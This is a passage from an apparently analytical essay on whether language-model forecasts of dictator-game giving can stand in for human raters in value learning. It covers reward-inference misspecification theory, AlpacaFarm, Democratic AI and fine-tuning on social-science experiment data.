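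The simulation assumes that everyone adopts one model's verdicts, so its percentages aren't predictions about society. For simulated raters, the disagreement between models matters more than these percentages. Two models could give nearly identical ratings in an ordinary dictator game, where the recipient is a stranger, and still disagree about a user who refuses to lend money to a cousin who never pays it back. A developer who had checked them only on the ordinary game wouldn't notice. The study measured the rules that models apply, not how people would judge the same cases, so it can't show which model would best substitute for human raters. The models, which include GPT-4o and Grok 2, are also old by now.

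### Should a value learner copy behaviour or approval?

Some of GPT-4's overestimate of what dictators give looks harmless if value learning should aim at what people endorse. Dictators' choices mix their idea of fairness with their wish to keep the money, and a system that advises on a division between two strangers doesn't need to account for that wish. A forecast that is too high for behaviour may therefore be close to what people approve of. GPT-4's average forecast lies between the quarter that Krupka and Weber's dictators gave and the half that their raters preferred.

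The details of GPT-4's forecast fit this defence badly, because it predicted too few even splits and too many people giving everything away. A quarter of Krupka and Weber's raters thought giving everything away was very inappropriate.

The opposing view is that a system asked for a forecast must predict what people will do, not what they ideally would do. A charity that budgeted on GPT-4's average forecast would receive over a quarter less than it expected. Supporters of this view can add that people can approve of generosity without giving up any money themselves. *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* describes two experiments by Dana and colleagues in which dictators, after deciding on a split, could pay one dollar to leave the game without the recipient finding out about it. In one experiment 28% left, and in the other 43% did. Those who left kept nine dollars, although they could have stayed,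 kept nine and given the recipient one. Some of them had planned to share equally. If people's fairness depends this much on what others expect of them, a system that learns from their stated approval may require sacrifices that they wouldn't make.

That is a real problem, but it also affects human raters, who give up nothing when they compare two chatbot answers for RLHF and prefer the generous one. A developer who distrusts approval that requires no sacrifice should change the question, perhaps by having raters judge advice that they would have to follow themselves. Making the simulated rater better at predicting how much people give in dictator games would not help, because it would then be imitating something that human raters were never asked to do.

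The two positions therefore apply to different uses of a model. When a model stands in for participants in an experiment, or predicts what users will donate, it should be judged against actual behaviour, and its forecasts need correcting. A model that stands in for raters should instead be judged against how people rate the same options. Few people in dictator games split the money evenly, but a simulated rater that nearly always preferred an even split to keeping everything might still be quite accurate. If a developer made it less generous because its forecasts of giving were twelve points too high, its ratings could get worse.

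This weakens the inference from biased forecasts to biased ratings, but it doesn't show that simulated raters are accurate. A simulated rater that always preferred the larger gift would be wrong in both its forecasts and its ratings, since people approve less of gifts above half and object to a model that gives away too much of its user's money.

Researchers could test whether a model distinguishes what people do from what they approve of by asking it about one new version of the dictator game. The model would forecast how much people give, predict how they rate each gift, and choose between pairs of advice. One group of people would play the game, and others would do the rating and choosing. If the model's forecast were too high but its choices of advice matched those of the human raters, its overestimate of giving would not have carried over to its ratings.

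## How an error in the forecast changes the learned values

If GPT-4's overestimate of giving does carry over to its ratings, the amount of harm depends on how the learning system interprets the choices in its data. Most of the relevant theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Researchers in that field usually worry about a slightly different problem, in which the choices are real but the system's model of how people choose is wrong.

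### Learning from choices with the wrong human model

The system needs a formula for the probability that a person with values $\theta$ makes choice $a$, written $\tilde\pi(a \mid \theta)$. In the simplest case, $\theta$ is a single number, such as the reward gap between an even split and keeping the money. After seeing the choices $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the system settles on the values that make them most likely:

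$$\tilde\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \tilde\pi(a_t \mid \theta)$$

People have true values $\theta^*$ and choose according to a formula $\pi^*(a \mid \theta)$. If the system assumes a different formula, it can learn the wrong values no matter how many choices it is trained on.

When a language model simulates the choices, the system can learn the wrong values even if its model of human choice is perfect, because people didn't make those choices. As with an inaccurate human model, the system interprets data from one source with a formula for another, so much of the same theory applies.

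*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related mismatch, in which the system's beliefs about its surroundings are slightly wrong. The resulting error enters the Bradley–Terry estimate as a separate term, in addition to the usual sampling error. For a simulated rater, the equivalent term is the rater's bias.

### A tiny error that ruins the inference

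Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct human model guarantees nearly correct values. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single decision is

$$D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a) \ln \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two formulas agree. If people choose an option 60% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is about 0.02. If people choose it 70% of the time, the divergence is about 0.08, so doubling the gap in probability roughly quadruples the divergence.

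Their first theorem is bad news. Take any human model, any set of observed choices and any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small. If people can choose from a continuous range, there is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than $\varepsilon$ in every situation, but for whom

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 > \frac{1}{2} \sup_{\theta, \theta'} \|\theta - \theta'\|^2$$

The right-hand side is half the largest squared distance between any two sets of values, so the system is about as wrong as it could be.

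Hong and colleagues illustrate the trick behind the proof with an abstract choice of a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the number is the share that a dictator gives, and that $\theta$ is near 0 for someone who likes low gifts and near 1 for someone who likes high ones. The system observes one dictator give everything and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. But she could be a selfish person who vastly overrates only gifts extremely close to that exact amount. The range is so narrow that this quirk hardly changes her behaviour overall, so the divergence is tiny, but the inference is almost completely wrong.

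Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice. The quirk has to occur at exactly the amounts that appear in the data, and the person would find amounts right next to them very unattractive. The trick has little effect when the list of possible gifts is short, because a small divergence then keeps the probability of every gift close to what the model assumes.

Some language models choose the same amount repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave exactly half every time when the stakes were low. But when a model always makes the same choice, its behaviour differs greatly from people's, and a developer with some human data would notice it.

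### When small errors stay small

The second theorem is more encouraging. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error is at most proportional to the divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[ D\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s, \theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s, \theta^*)\big) \right]$$

The expectation on the left is over the data that people might produce, and the one on the right is over the situations $s$ that they meet. Halving the model's error in the probabilities cuts the divergence to about a quarter, which roughly halves the bound on the error in the values.

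The number $c$ comes from the condition. When $\theta$ is a single number, the condition is

$$\frac{d^2}{d\theta^2} \ln \pi(a \mid \theta) \le -c \quad \text{for some } c > 0$$

for every choice and every value of $\theta$, and it must hold for both the human model and people's real behaviour. If we plot the logarithm of a choice's probability against the person's values, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least a fixed amount. Hong and colleagues' intuition is that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding.

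They also give a counterexample, a small maze in which going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Something similar could happen with helping. A person who doesn't care about her cousin refuses to lend him money, and one who cares somewhat lends it. One who cares a great deal might also refuse, because she thinks the loan would fund his gambling. A refusal then fits two very different sets of values, and a small error in the human model can change which one the system infers.

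The condition also fails when a choice is equally likely under many values. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, dictators with a beta of 0.55 and 0.9 both split the money evenly, so the system can't infer from an even split which beta a dictator has. The Bradley–Terry formula meets the condition only if reward gaps are bounded. The curvature is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when opinion is evenly divided but under 0.05 when 95% of people agree, so the guarantee is much weaker for questions on which nearly everybody agrees.

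For simulated choices, the guarantee needs less. Let $q$ be the simulator's choice probabilities, and suppose the human model describes people correctly. Between the best-fitting values and the true ones, the average log-likelihood of the simulated choices drops by $D(q \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid \theta^*)) - D(q \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde\theta))$. Strong log-concavity makes the drop at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$. With unlimited simulated choices, therefore,

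$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D\big(q \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid \theta^*)\big)$$

Only the human model has to satisfy the condition, and the simulator can behave in any way. The divergence on the right is how far simulated choices are from people's choices, and a developer can estimate it only with human data.

### What the experiments found

Hong and colleagues tested their theory in three small gridworlds, where a player tried to reach a goal of unknown value without stepping in lava and could settle for a safer, smaller prize on the way. Some simulated players underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others cared too little about later rewards. In a second set of tests, simulated players steered a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, and the system had to infer the landing pad's location. Some of these players misjudged the engines, and others were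 still learning the game. In every case, the error in the inferred reward rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then changed the system's model of human play step by step from near-perfect play to the imitation. The inferred reward became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the reward.

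This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The imitation served as both the truth and the endpoint of the path towards it, so the human model was bound to be right eventually. The system also had to learn only one number in each experiment, while describing how people feel about sharing money takes several.

The theory guarantees far less than the experiments found. For players who are too impatient, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by a multiple of the error in the discount factor, which says how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. In the gridworlds, with five possible moves and a top reward of 3, assuming 0.97 when the truth is 0.98 gives a bound of

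$$\frac{2 \times 5 \times 3}{0.02 \times 0.03} \times 0.01 = 500$$

A divergence of 0.08 already corresponds to a twenty-point error in a probability, so a bound of 500 rules out almost nothing.

### Why Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the Boltzmann model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to many options and to sequences of actions. They showed that a system using this model correctly learns the best course of action as long as people choose the best action in each situation more often than any other. The system learns the right ranking of all courses of action only if the model has no error except in the "temperature", which describes how consistently people choose the better option.

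The temperature result is useful for simulated raters, which tend to vary less than people. For example, a simulated rater might pick an answer 90% of the time when only 60% of people prefer it. If the rater exaggerated every preference by the same factor on the log-odds scale, the learned ranking would still be correct. A bias towards generosity is a different kind of error because it raises only some options' scores.

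A second paper by Skalse and Abate, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), allows for degrees of error. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all courses of action identically, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. For any human model in which the probabilities of actions change smoothly with rewards, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce an error close to 1. A slight mistake about the discount factor, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce an error of 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

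The result about small changes in behaviour arises when people appear nearly indifferent. If 50.1% prefer an even split, its reward advantage is 0.004. If a simulator reports 49.9%, the advantage becomes −0.004. This error is a trivial 0.008 on Hong and colleagues' measure, but for Skalse and Abate the learned reward is exactly backwards. Both descriptions are correct, and which matters more depends on why the gap is small. People may not care which option they get, in which case a reversal does them little harm. Or they may care a lot but choose carelessly, in which case a system that confidently pursues the wrong option could do real harm.

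The result about discounting relies on rewards that cancel out. For example, a reward function might give a player 980,000 points for entering a room and take away a million when the player leaves one step later. If the system assumes a discount factor of 0.98, the two amounts cancel, so the observed behaviour can't rule such rewards out. If the true factor is 0.99, they leave a penalty of 10,000 points, which can outweigh everything the player really cares about. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that nobody has shown strong log-concavity to be typical of human behaviour.

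Hong and colleagues bound the average error for people with one particular set of true values. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every reward function the system might face, but they acknowledge that ruling out strange reward functions in advance could remove some of their negative results, as long as the true one is not ruled out.

The more optimistic theory seems closer to the truth for a dictator game, except when opinion is almost evenly split. The game ends after the dictator makes one choice, so there are no later rewards to discount and no payments that could cancel out. The pessimistic results would matter more if developers used simulated people to teach an AI agent about long tasks, where a small error in the model of people's patience could badly distort what the agent learns.

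Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as impatience or excessive optimism and tested how well a system could infer their rewards when its model of them was wrong. When the system treated a biased person as rational apart from random mistakes, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias helped even when the assumed strength was somewhat wrong. By analogy, a developer might do better with no simulated ratings than with uncorrected ones, but might benefit from the ratings after correcting for roughly how generous they are.

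The simulated ratings alone can't show how much to allow for error in the forecast. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a system can't reliably learn people's values and their biases from the same data if it only looks for the simplest joint explanation. Similarly, a language model could produce a thousand simulated votes for sharing either because people are kind and it forecasts them accurately, or because it forecasts selfish people as kinder than they are.

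### When the system is wrong about the options

A system can also misinterpret a choice because it doesn't know what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet next to it will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

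"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" sorts mistakes about which options a person had into five classes, and uses simulations to measure how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true options. The typical mistake didn't reduce the reward, because the robot would have acted the same way without it. In one class, where the best option was both available to the person and on the robot's list, assuming that people had more options than they did helped slightly. But in the worst class the average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less in the others, and the largest loss was about 25. In that class, the person lacks the best option and has some that the robot doesn't know about. Her choice can then be the worst one on the robot's list, and the robot learns the opposite of what she wants.

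List's taking games show how this could happen with dictators. Suppose a dictator can take up to five dollars from the recipient but neither gives nor takes. If a system's list of her options leaves out taking, giving nothing is the least generous choice on it, so the system will infer that she doesn't care about the recipient, even though she passed up five dollars for the recipient's sake.

A rater who compares two answers poses less of a problem, because the system knows both options. When a model forecasts choices in a game, nobody can see which options it considered. GPT-4's forecasts for games with an option to take looked far too generous, as they would if it had overlooked that option. But it can't have overlooked the option completely, because it correctly predicted that fewer people would give.

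### Fitting Fehr–Schmidt to the forecasts

How GPT-4's errors affect a value learner depends heavily on the learner's model of human behavior. For example, a system might use the Fehr–Schmidt model, in which dictators with a beta below 1/2 keep everything and those with a beta above 1/2 give half. It would estimate how many people have a beta above 1/2 from the dictators who kept everything or gave half. Capraro and colleagues provide both sets of figures for 41 games.

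| | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gave nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Gave half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Share of these two groups with beta above 1/2 | 43% | 41% |
| Gave everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Gave another amount | 30.9% | 40.4% |

The bias nearly disappears because GPT-4 underestimated both groups by similar proportions, so the ratio between them hardly changes. The system would predict that people give about 21% on average, whichever column it was fitted to. That prediction would be too pessimistic, even though the system had learned from forecasts that were too optimistic.

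This happens only because the system discards the evidence that contains the error. The Fehr–Schmidt model assigns probability zero to the choices of people who give everything and of most people who give other amounts, so the system ignores 39% of the real dictators and 62% of the forecast ones. These zero probabilities make the divergence in Hong and colleagues' theorem infinite. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot switch to a safe behaviour when it observes a choice that its model treats as impossible. Here the model treats most of the forecast choices as impossible, which is a good reason to follow that advice.

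A more general model of altruism would preserve the error. Andreoni and Miller's formula allows for people who value a stranger's money more than their own, and a system using it would overestimate the share of people who give everything by a factor of 2.5. Even the Fehr–Schmidt model shows a large bias if the system fits it to average giving instead. Fitting it to GPT-4's average puts about 85% of people above 1/2, while fitting it to the human average puts only 61% there.

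### Treating choices as votes

Reward models for chatbots use the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes an error in the forecast more likely to change the learned values. The six all-or-nothing games, which differed only in the verb, suit the formula because each has two options. If each dictator's choice counts as a vote, the reward gap between the generous and selfish options is the log-odds of choosing the generous one.

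| Verb | Gap from people's choices | Gap from GPT-4's forecasts | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | −2.94 | −0.54 | 2.40 |
| Give | −2.38 | −0.73 | 1.65 |
| Donate | −2.04 | −0.67 | 1.37 |
| Demand | −1.77 | −0.51 | 1.26 |
| Take | −1.70 | −0.41 | 1.29 |
| Steal | −0.87 | +0.20 | 1.07 |

(Capraro and colleagues' text rounds the human figure for "steal" down to 29%, which gives a gap of −0.90.)

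The ranking flips only for "steal". Most people stole, but GPT-4 forecast that 55% wouldn't, so a reward model trained on that forecast would score the generous act above the selfish one. "Boost" has by far the largest shift, but so few people were willing to boost the recipient that the selfish option still scores higher. A shift of 1.1 flips the ranking when between 25% and 50% of people choose the generous option, and "steal" is the only verb in that range.

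A roughly constant error in the forecasts causes an uneven error in the learned rewards. GPT-4's forecasts were about 24 points too high for each of the five verbs other than "boost", but the shift in reward ranges from 1.07 to 1.65, because a few points change the log-odds much more near 10% than near 50%. Subtracting 24 points from the forecasts before training would therefore work better than subtracting a fixed amount from the learned rewards.

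The bound from strong log-concavity is also tighter for some verbs than for others. For "steal", the divergence between forecast and observed choices is 0.14 and $c$ is 0.21, so the bound on the reward error is about 1.16, close to the actual error of 1.07. For "boost", the bound is 4.5, nearly twice the actual error, because so few people chose to boost.

With three options, the forecasts cause a different reversal. In the standard games, people gave nothing more often than half, and half more often than everything. GPT-4 forecast that people would give everything more often than half, so a system that treated the forecast choices as votes would learn that people prefer total sacrifice to equality.

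Dictators' choices are not ratings, however, because raters have no money at stake. Many of those who stole would presumably agree that it is better not to, so the flipped ranking is closer to what people approve of than the original. Ranking total sacrifice above equality does not match what people approve of, since Krupka and Weber's raters clearly preferred the even split. These calculations show how a reward model would change if a simulated rater, in predicting ratings, made an error as large as GPT-4's.

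### How accurate is accurate enough?

Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a system needs to know what people really want if it is meant to understand their preferences, but not if it only imitates them. How accurate simulated feedback needs to be also depends on what it is used for.

A developer who only wants to know which of two answers people prefer can tolerate large errors, as long as the simulated share stays on the same side of 50% as the true one. A rater that overstates support for generous answers by 25 points ranks a pair wrongly only when true support is between 25% and 50%, and one that overstates it by 2 points does so only when true support is between 48% and 50%. So the developer needs to know how many pairs are close calls, which the average error doesn't show. When there are several options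 and only the best one matters, the forecast has to rank the same option first as people do. In GPT-4's forecasts for the 41 games, giving nothing stays ahead of giving everything by only 0.7 points.

Setting a level needs much more accuracy. A chatbot that weighs generosity against, say, the user's wish to save money needs to know how large the reward gap is, as well as which option is ahead. If the true share is $p$ and the simulated share is off by a small amount $e$, the gap is off by about

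$$\frac{e}{p(1 - p)}$$

An error of 0.2 in the gap makes the odds wrong by about 22%. If the developer can accept that, the simulated share can be off by up to 5 points when opinion is evenly divided, about 2 points when 10% of people favour an option, and about 1 point when 5% do. GPT-4's errors of 22 to 32 points in the all-or-nothing games are far too large.

Small errors in near-unanimous preferences can also become large when a reward model combines those preferences. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers a reward model that learns how option A compares with C and how C compares with B, then uses both to predict how A compares with B. In the paper's example, 99% of people prefer A to C and 2% prefer C to B. If the model learns 98.01% for the first figure, it predicts that 50% of people prefer A to B. If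 it learns 99.99% instead, the paper's formula gives over 99%, although the paper prints 96%, apparently by mistake. A simulated rater that gives nearly the same verdict every time puts the reward model in this sensitive range.

A rater that never varies provides no information about levels. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves something similar for people who are still learning to act well. If their choices follow the Boltzmann model, so that they choose better options more often but sometimes pick worse ones, a system can bound its error about their full preferences. Knowing only that they learn to do nearly as well as possible isn't enough in general, because their choices may never show how much worse the other options are. A simulated rater that always chooses the even split might be right about which option people prefer, but its choices don't show how much of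 something else people would give up for it.

Representing minorities is harder still, because an error has to be small compared with the size of the minority. In a simulated panel of 1,000 dictators that matched GPT-4's forecasts, 216 would give everything instead of 85, and 157 would split evenly instead of 259. At least 23% of the panel would have to change their choice to make the groups the right size, and correcting the panel's average wouldn't do that.

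An ordinary reward model would fail to represent a minority's preferences even if every simulated choice were accurate. If 73% of people always prefer an even split and the rest never do, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the even split a reward advantage of 1. The advantage is the same if everybody chooses the even split 73% of the time. A developer who wants to serve both groups in the first case has to model them separately, which requires accurate ratings for each group.

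## Training on simulated raters and correcting them with human data

The most direct way to find out whether simulated ratings do harm is to train one system on them and another on human ratings, then ask people which gives better answers. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this with models that are now long out of date. Its tests did not involve fairness, but they show that a simulated rater can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other and still train a worse system.

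### Thirteen simulated annotators

Dubois and colleagues started with LLaMA 7B, a small Meta model that had already been trained on 10,000 examples to follow instructions. The model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and both crowdworkers and simulated raters picked the better answer in each pair. To simulate raters, the researchers sent the pairs to several OpenAI models under different prompts, which gave them 13 "annotators" whose choices differed somewhat.

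The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. A thousand simulated judgements cost $12, compared with $300 for human ones.

The crowdworkers were a narrow group to compare against, though, because the researchers kept only the 16 of 34 applicants who agreed with them more than 70% of the time. Simulated raters did worse in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, which used a far more international group of people.

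A single GPT-4 prompt was also much more consistent than people. One of its judgements differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 26% for the 13 annotators. To imitate human inconsistency during training, Dubois and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the annotators' verdicts. If a share $P$ of verdicts favours an answer, the share after the reversals is

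$$P' = 0.75P + 0.25(1 - P) = 0.25 + 0.5P$$

If randomly reversing some of a simulated rater's choices lowers an answer's apparent support from 90% to 70%, the answer stays ahead, but its Bradley–Terry reward advantage falls from 2.2 to 0.85. Random reversals can't correct a bias towards generosity, because an option that the rater wrongly puts above 50% stays above 50%.

The researchers made the raters noisier on purpose, to reproduce a problem called over-optimisation. When they trained the model on human ratings, people liked its answers more and more for a while, and then less, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. The noisy annotators reproduced this rise and fall. With the single GPT-4 prompt the decline never came, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that much longer training was safe. (GPT-4 also judged the results in that test, which would have hidden any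 bias of its own.)

The researchers then had people compare the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Source of the training ratings | How often people preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| One consistent GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| No ratings (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 annotators with a quarter of verdicts reversed | 43% |

GPT-4's ratings produced about half the improvement that human ratings did. The annotators that best imitated human disagreement produced no improvement. With 805 comparisons per model, each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so it is possible, though unlikely, that the gap between 55% and 50% is due to chance.

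The noisy annotators ranked training methods almost exactly as human data did. Dubois and colleagues conclude that these annotators are better for comparing methods, and that a consistent rater is better for training a system people will use. This advice works when the aim is simply a better answer, but on questions of fairness, a consistent rater hides how strongly people prefer one option to another.

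People and simulated raters also shared a bias toward longer answers, and training more than doubled the length of the model's answers. Comparing human and simulated ratings can't reveal a bias that both share.

### Choices simulated from human ratings

A developer can also train the simulated rater on human data before using it. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind study, the simulated rater is a reward model trained on human choices. It scores two answers, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a probability, and a random draw with that probability picks the winner. Its choices therefore vary most when the two answers have similar scores, which is more realistic than reversing a quarter of all verdicts.

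Asghari and colleagues used this rater to test a way of training that needs fewer choices. The standard method collects all the choices between the untrained model's answers before training starts. Theirs updates the model after every 64 prompts and uses uncertainty about the rewards to select which answers to compare next. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it did as well as the standard method with 200,000. Extrapolating from this, they project that a million choices would do as well as a billion with the standard method.

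The study can't show whether the simulated choices were accurate, because the simulated rater that made them also scored the final answers. If it overrated generous advice, training would make the advice more generous and the score would rise. The simulated choices also follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the learning system assumes, but real people's choices probably don't.

The result could even weaken the main argument for simulated raters, which is that human ratings are expensive. If the tenfold saving holds for real people, the human ratings would cost $20,000 instead of $200,000 at Lambert's lowest price of about a dollar per judgement.

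### A redistribution rule that people voted on

The closest case to fairness is an experiment in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, one player receives ten coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between two and ten. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund, the fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

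No simple rule works well for everyone. If all players get equal shares, people can profit from the fund without paying in, and contributions fall over time. If each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in, contributions rise but the rich player stays far ahead. A third rule sets each player's share by the fraction of their own coins they contribute, so a poor player who gives everything does well, but the rich player contributes less when the others are much poorer.

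To find a better rule, the researchers first trained small neural networks to imitate how earlier participants played. They then used another network to search for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, new participants played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last set of rounds for real money.

| Rival to the AI-designed rule | Votes for the AI-designed rule |
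|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| 1.6 times one's own contribution | 60.8% |
| Shares based on the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule designed with self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Former players trained to divide the fund | 62.4% |

The winning rule also rewards people for the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

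The vote against the rule designed with self-interested players is the most useful one here, because it compares fitted simulated people with unfitted ones. The researchers designed both rules in the same way, except that one set of simulated players imitated human contributions and the other had learned to maximise its own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, the second rule paid mostly the three poorer players, but the rich player soon stopped contributing and everybody lost out. Human data therefore mattered a good deal in some versions of the game, but when all four players started with ten coins, the two rules did about equally well, with 47.9% of people voting for the one fitted to human data.

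The experiment is weaker evidence about simulated judgements of fairness. The simulated players imitated people's contributions, but they voted according to a formula:

$$P(\text{vote for A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the player's payouts under the two rules, each divided by the number of coins the player started with and added up over the rounds. If $R_A$ is 1 higher than $R_B$, the player votes for A 80% of the time. Koster and colleagues chose this formula because payouts had best predicted people's votes in pilot experiments. Each simulated player therefore votes only for its own payout and has no opinion about what the others deserve. Koster and colleagues still used this method to find a rule that people liked, even though it didn't simulate what people think is fair.

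### Fairness from unfitted simulated people

A direct test would train a reward model on an unfitted language model's judgements about sharing money, then ask people to judge the resulting system. Such a test may exist, but the closest published example seems to be *LLM Economist* by Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), which designs a tax system for 100 simulated workers.

Each worker is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B playing a character, such as an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Another copy acts as the planner and adjusts the tax rates to raise the workers' total welfare. In some runs, the workers also decide whether they are satisfied with their taxes, or vote on whether to replace the planner. One entrepreneur is satisfied because he would keep 68 cents of the next dollar he earns and had wanted at least 65.

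The workers' incomes follow US Census data, but their satisfaction comes only from the language model. Karten and colleagues measure success by the welfare of these same workers, so their results wouldn't show whether real entrepreneurs would object to the tax rates. The planner's fairness standard also comes mostly from a formula that the researchers wrote, which gives twice as much weight to the welfare of someone who earns half as much. The study is therefore an example of designing policy with simulated citizens whose satisfaction wasn't fitted to human data, and only partly of learning fairness from them.

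An earlier project, whose agents were not fitted to human data, shows how such a design can go wrong. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the AI Economist, in which artificial agents earned money by building houses in a video game and an AI planner set their taxes. The planner chose rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for those on lower incomes. Few governments would consider such rates, and Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that simulated agents may respond to taxes differently from people.

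### Fine-tuning on past experiments

The most obvious correction is to continue training the model on people's actual responses. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 American experiments. The model learns to predict each person's answer from a description of the person and what they read in the experiment.

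The researchers judged the predictions by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the predicted answers along the scale to turn them into the real ones. In the earlier example of 100 dictators, 50 gave nothing, 40 gave half and 10 gave everything, but the forecast was 40, 60 and 0. To correct the prediction, one must move 10 people from half to nothing and 10 from half to everything. Each move covers half the scale, so the distance is

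$$0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 0.5 = 0.10$$

even though the two averages are equal.

Kolluri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 170 of the experiments and tested it on the other 40.

| Predictions for the 40 unseen experiments | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen before fine-tuning | 0.205 |
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
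| Qwen after fine-tuning | 0.151 |
| Human answers, randomly resampled | 0.125 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 26%. This understates the improvement, because random variation in the human samples alone produces a distance of about 0.125. Fine-tuning removed about two thirds of the error above that level. But the original model was easy to improve on, since it did no better than spreading its answers evenly.

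Accuracy in predicting individuals' answers fell slightly, from 72.9% to 69.5%. Reproducing the spread of answers in a group conflicts with predicting each person's answer. If a third of people choose the bottom of a scale, a third the middle and a third the top, a model that always predicts the middle is off by a third of the scale on average. A model that reproduces all three groups, without knowing who belongs to which, is off by 44% of the scale on average. The second model is much better for a simulated panel, but the first may be better for predicting what one user wants.

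Fine-tuning helped most when the model had seen part of the same experiment. When Kolluri and colleagues trained a smaller model on three quarters of the experimental conditions, its predictions for the remaining conditions came 71% closer to the human answers, compared with 49% for new questions in familiar experiments. A developer with human data on several versions of the dictator game might therefore get good forecasts for another version, but probably worse ones for a different kind of decision.

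*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found similar limits in a small study of one very small model. Fine-tuning on American opinion polls reduced the distance between the model's answers and people's on new poll questions from 0.22 to 0.13. The benefit carried over only between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. Fine-tuning also had side effects. For example, the model became less creative at other tasks after training on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*.

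Jo also tried a much simpler correction, adjusting the temperature, a single setting that controls how varied the model's answers are. This reduced the distance to 0.17. Adjusting the temperature can make an overconfident model's predictions less certain, but it can't change which of two answers the model rates as more likely. It therefore couldn't correct GPT-4's prediction that giving everything was more common than giving half.

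SocSci210 contains only American samples, so it can't show whether fine-tuning would improve forecasts for Norway or China. Fine-tuning on it also trains the model to predict how people respond in experiments, which may not make the model a better judge of advice about giving.

### Fitting traits to human decisions

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and fits the prompt to human data. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) tell GPT-4.1 that it is a player with given levels of altruism, risk aversion, fairness, trust and strategic sophistication, and then have it play a game. For example, the player might have an altruism of 2 out of 5 and a risk aversion of 4 out of 5. Five traits with five levels each give 3,125 possible players.

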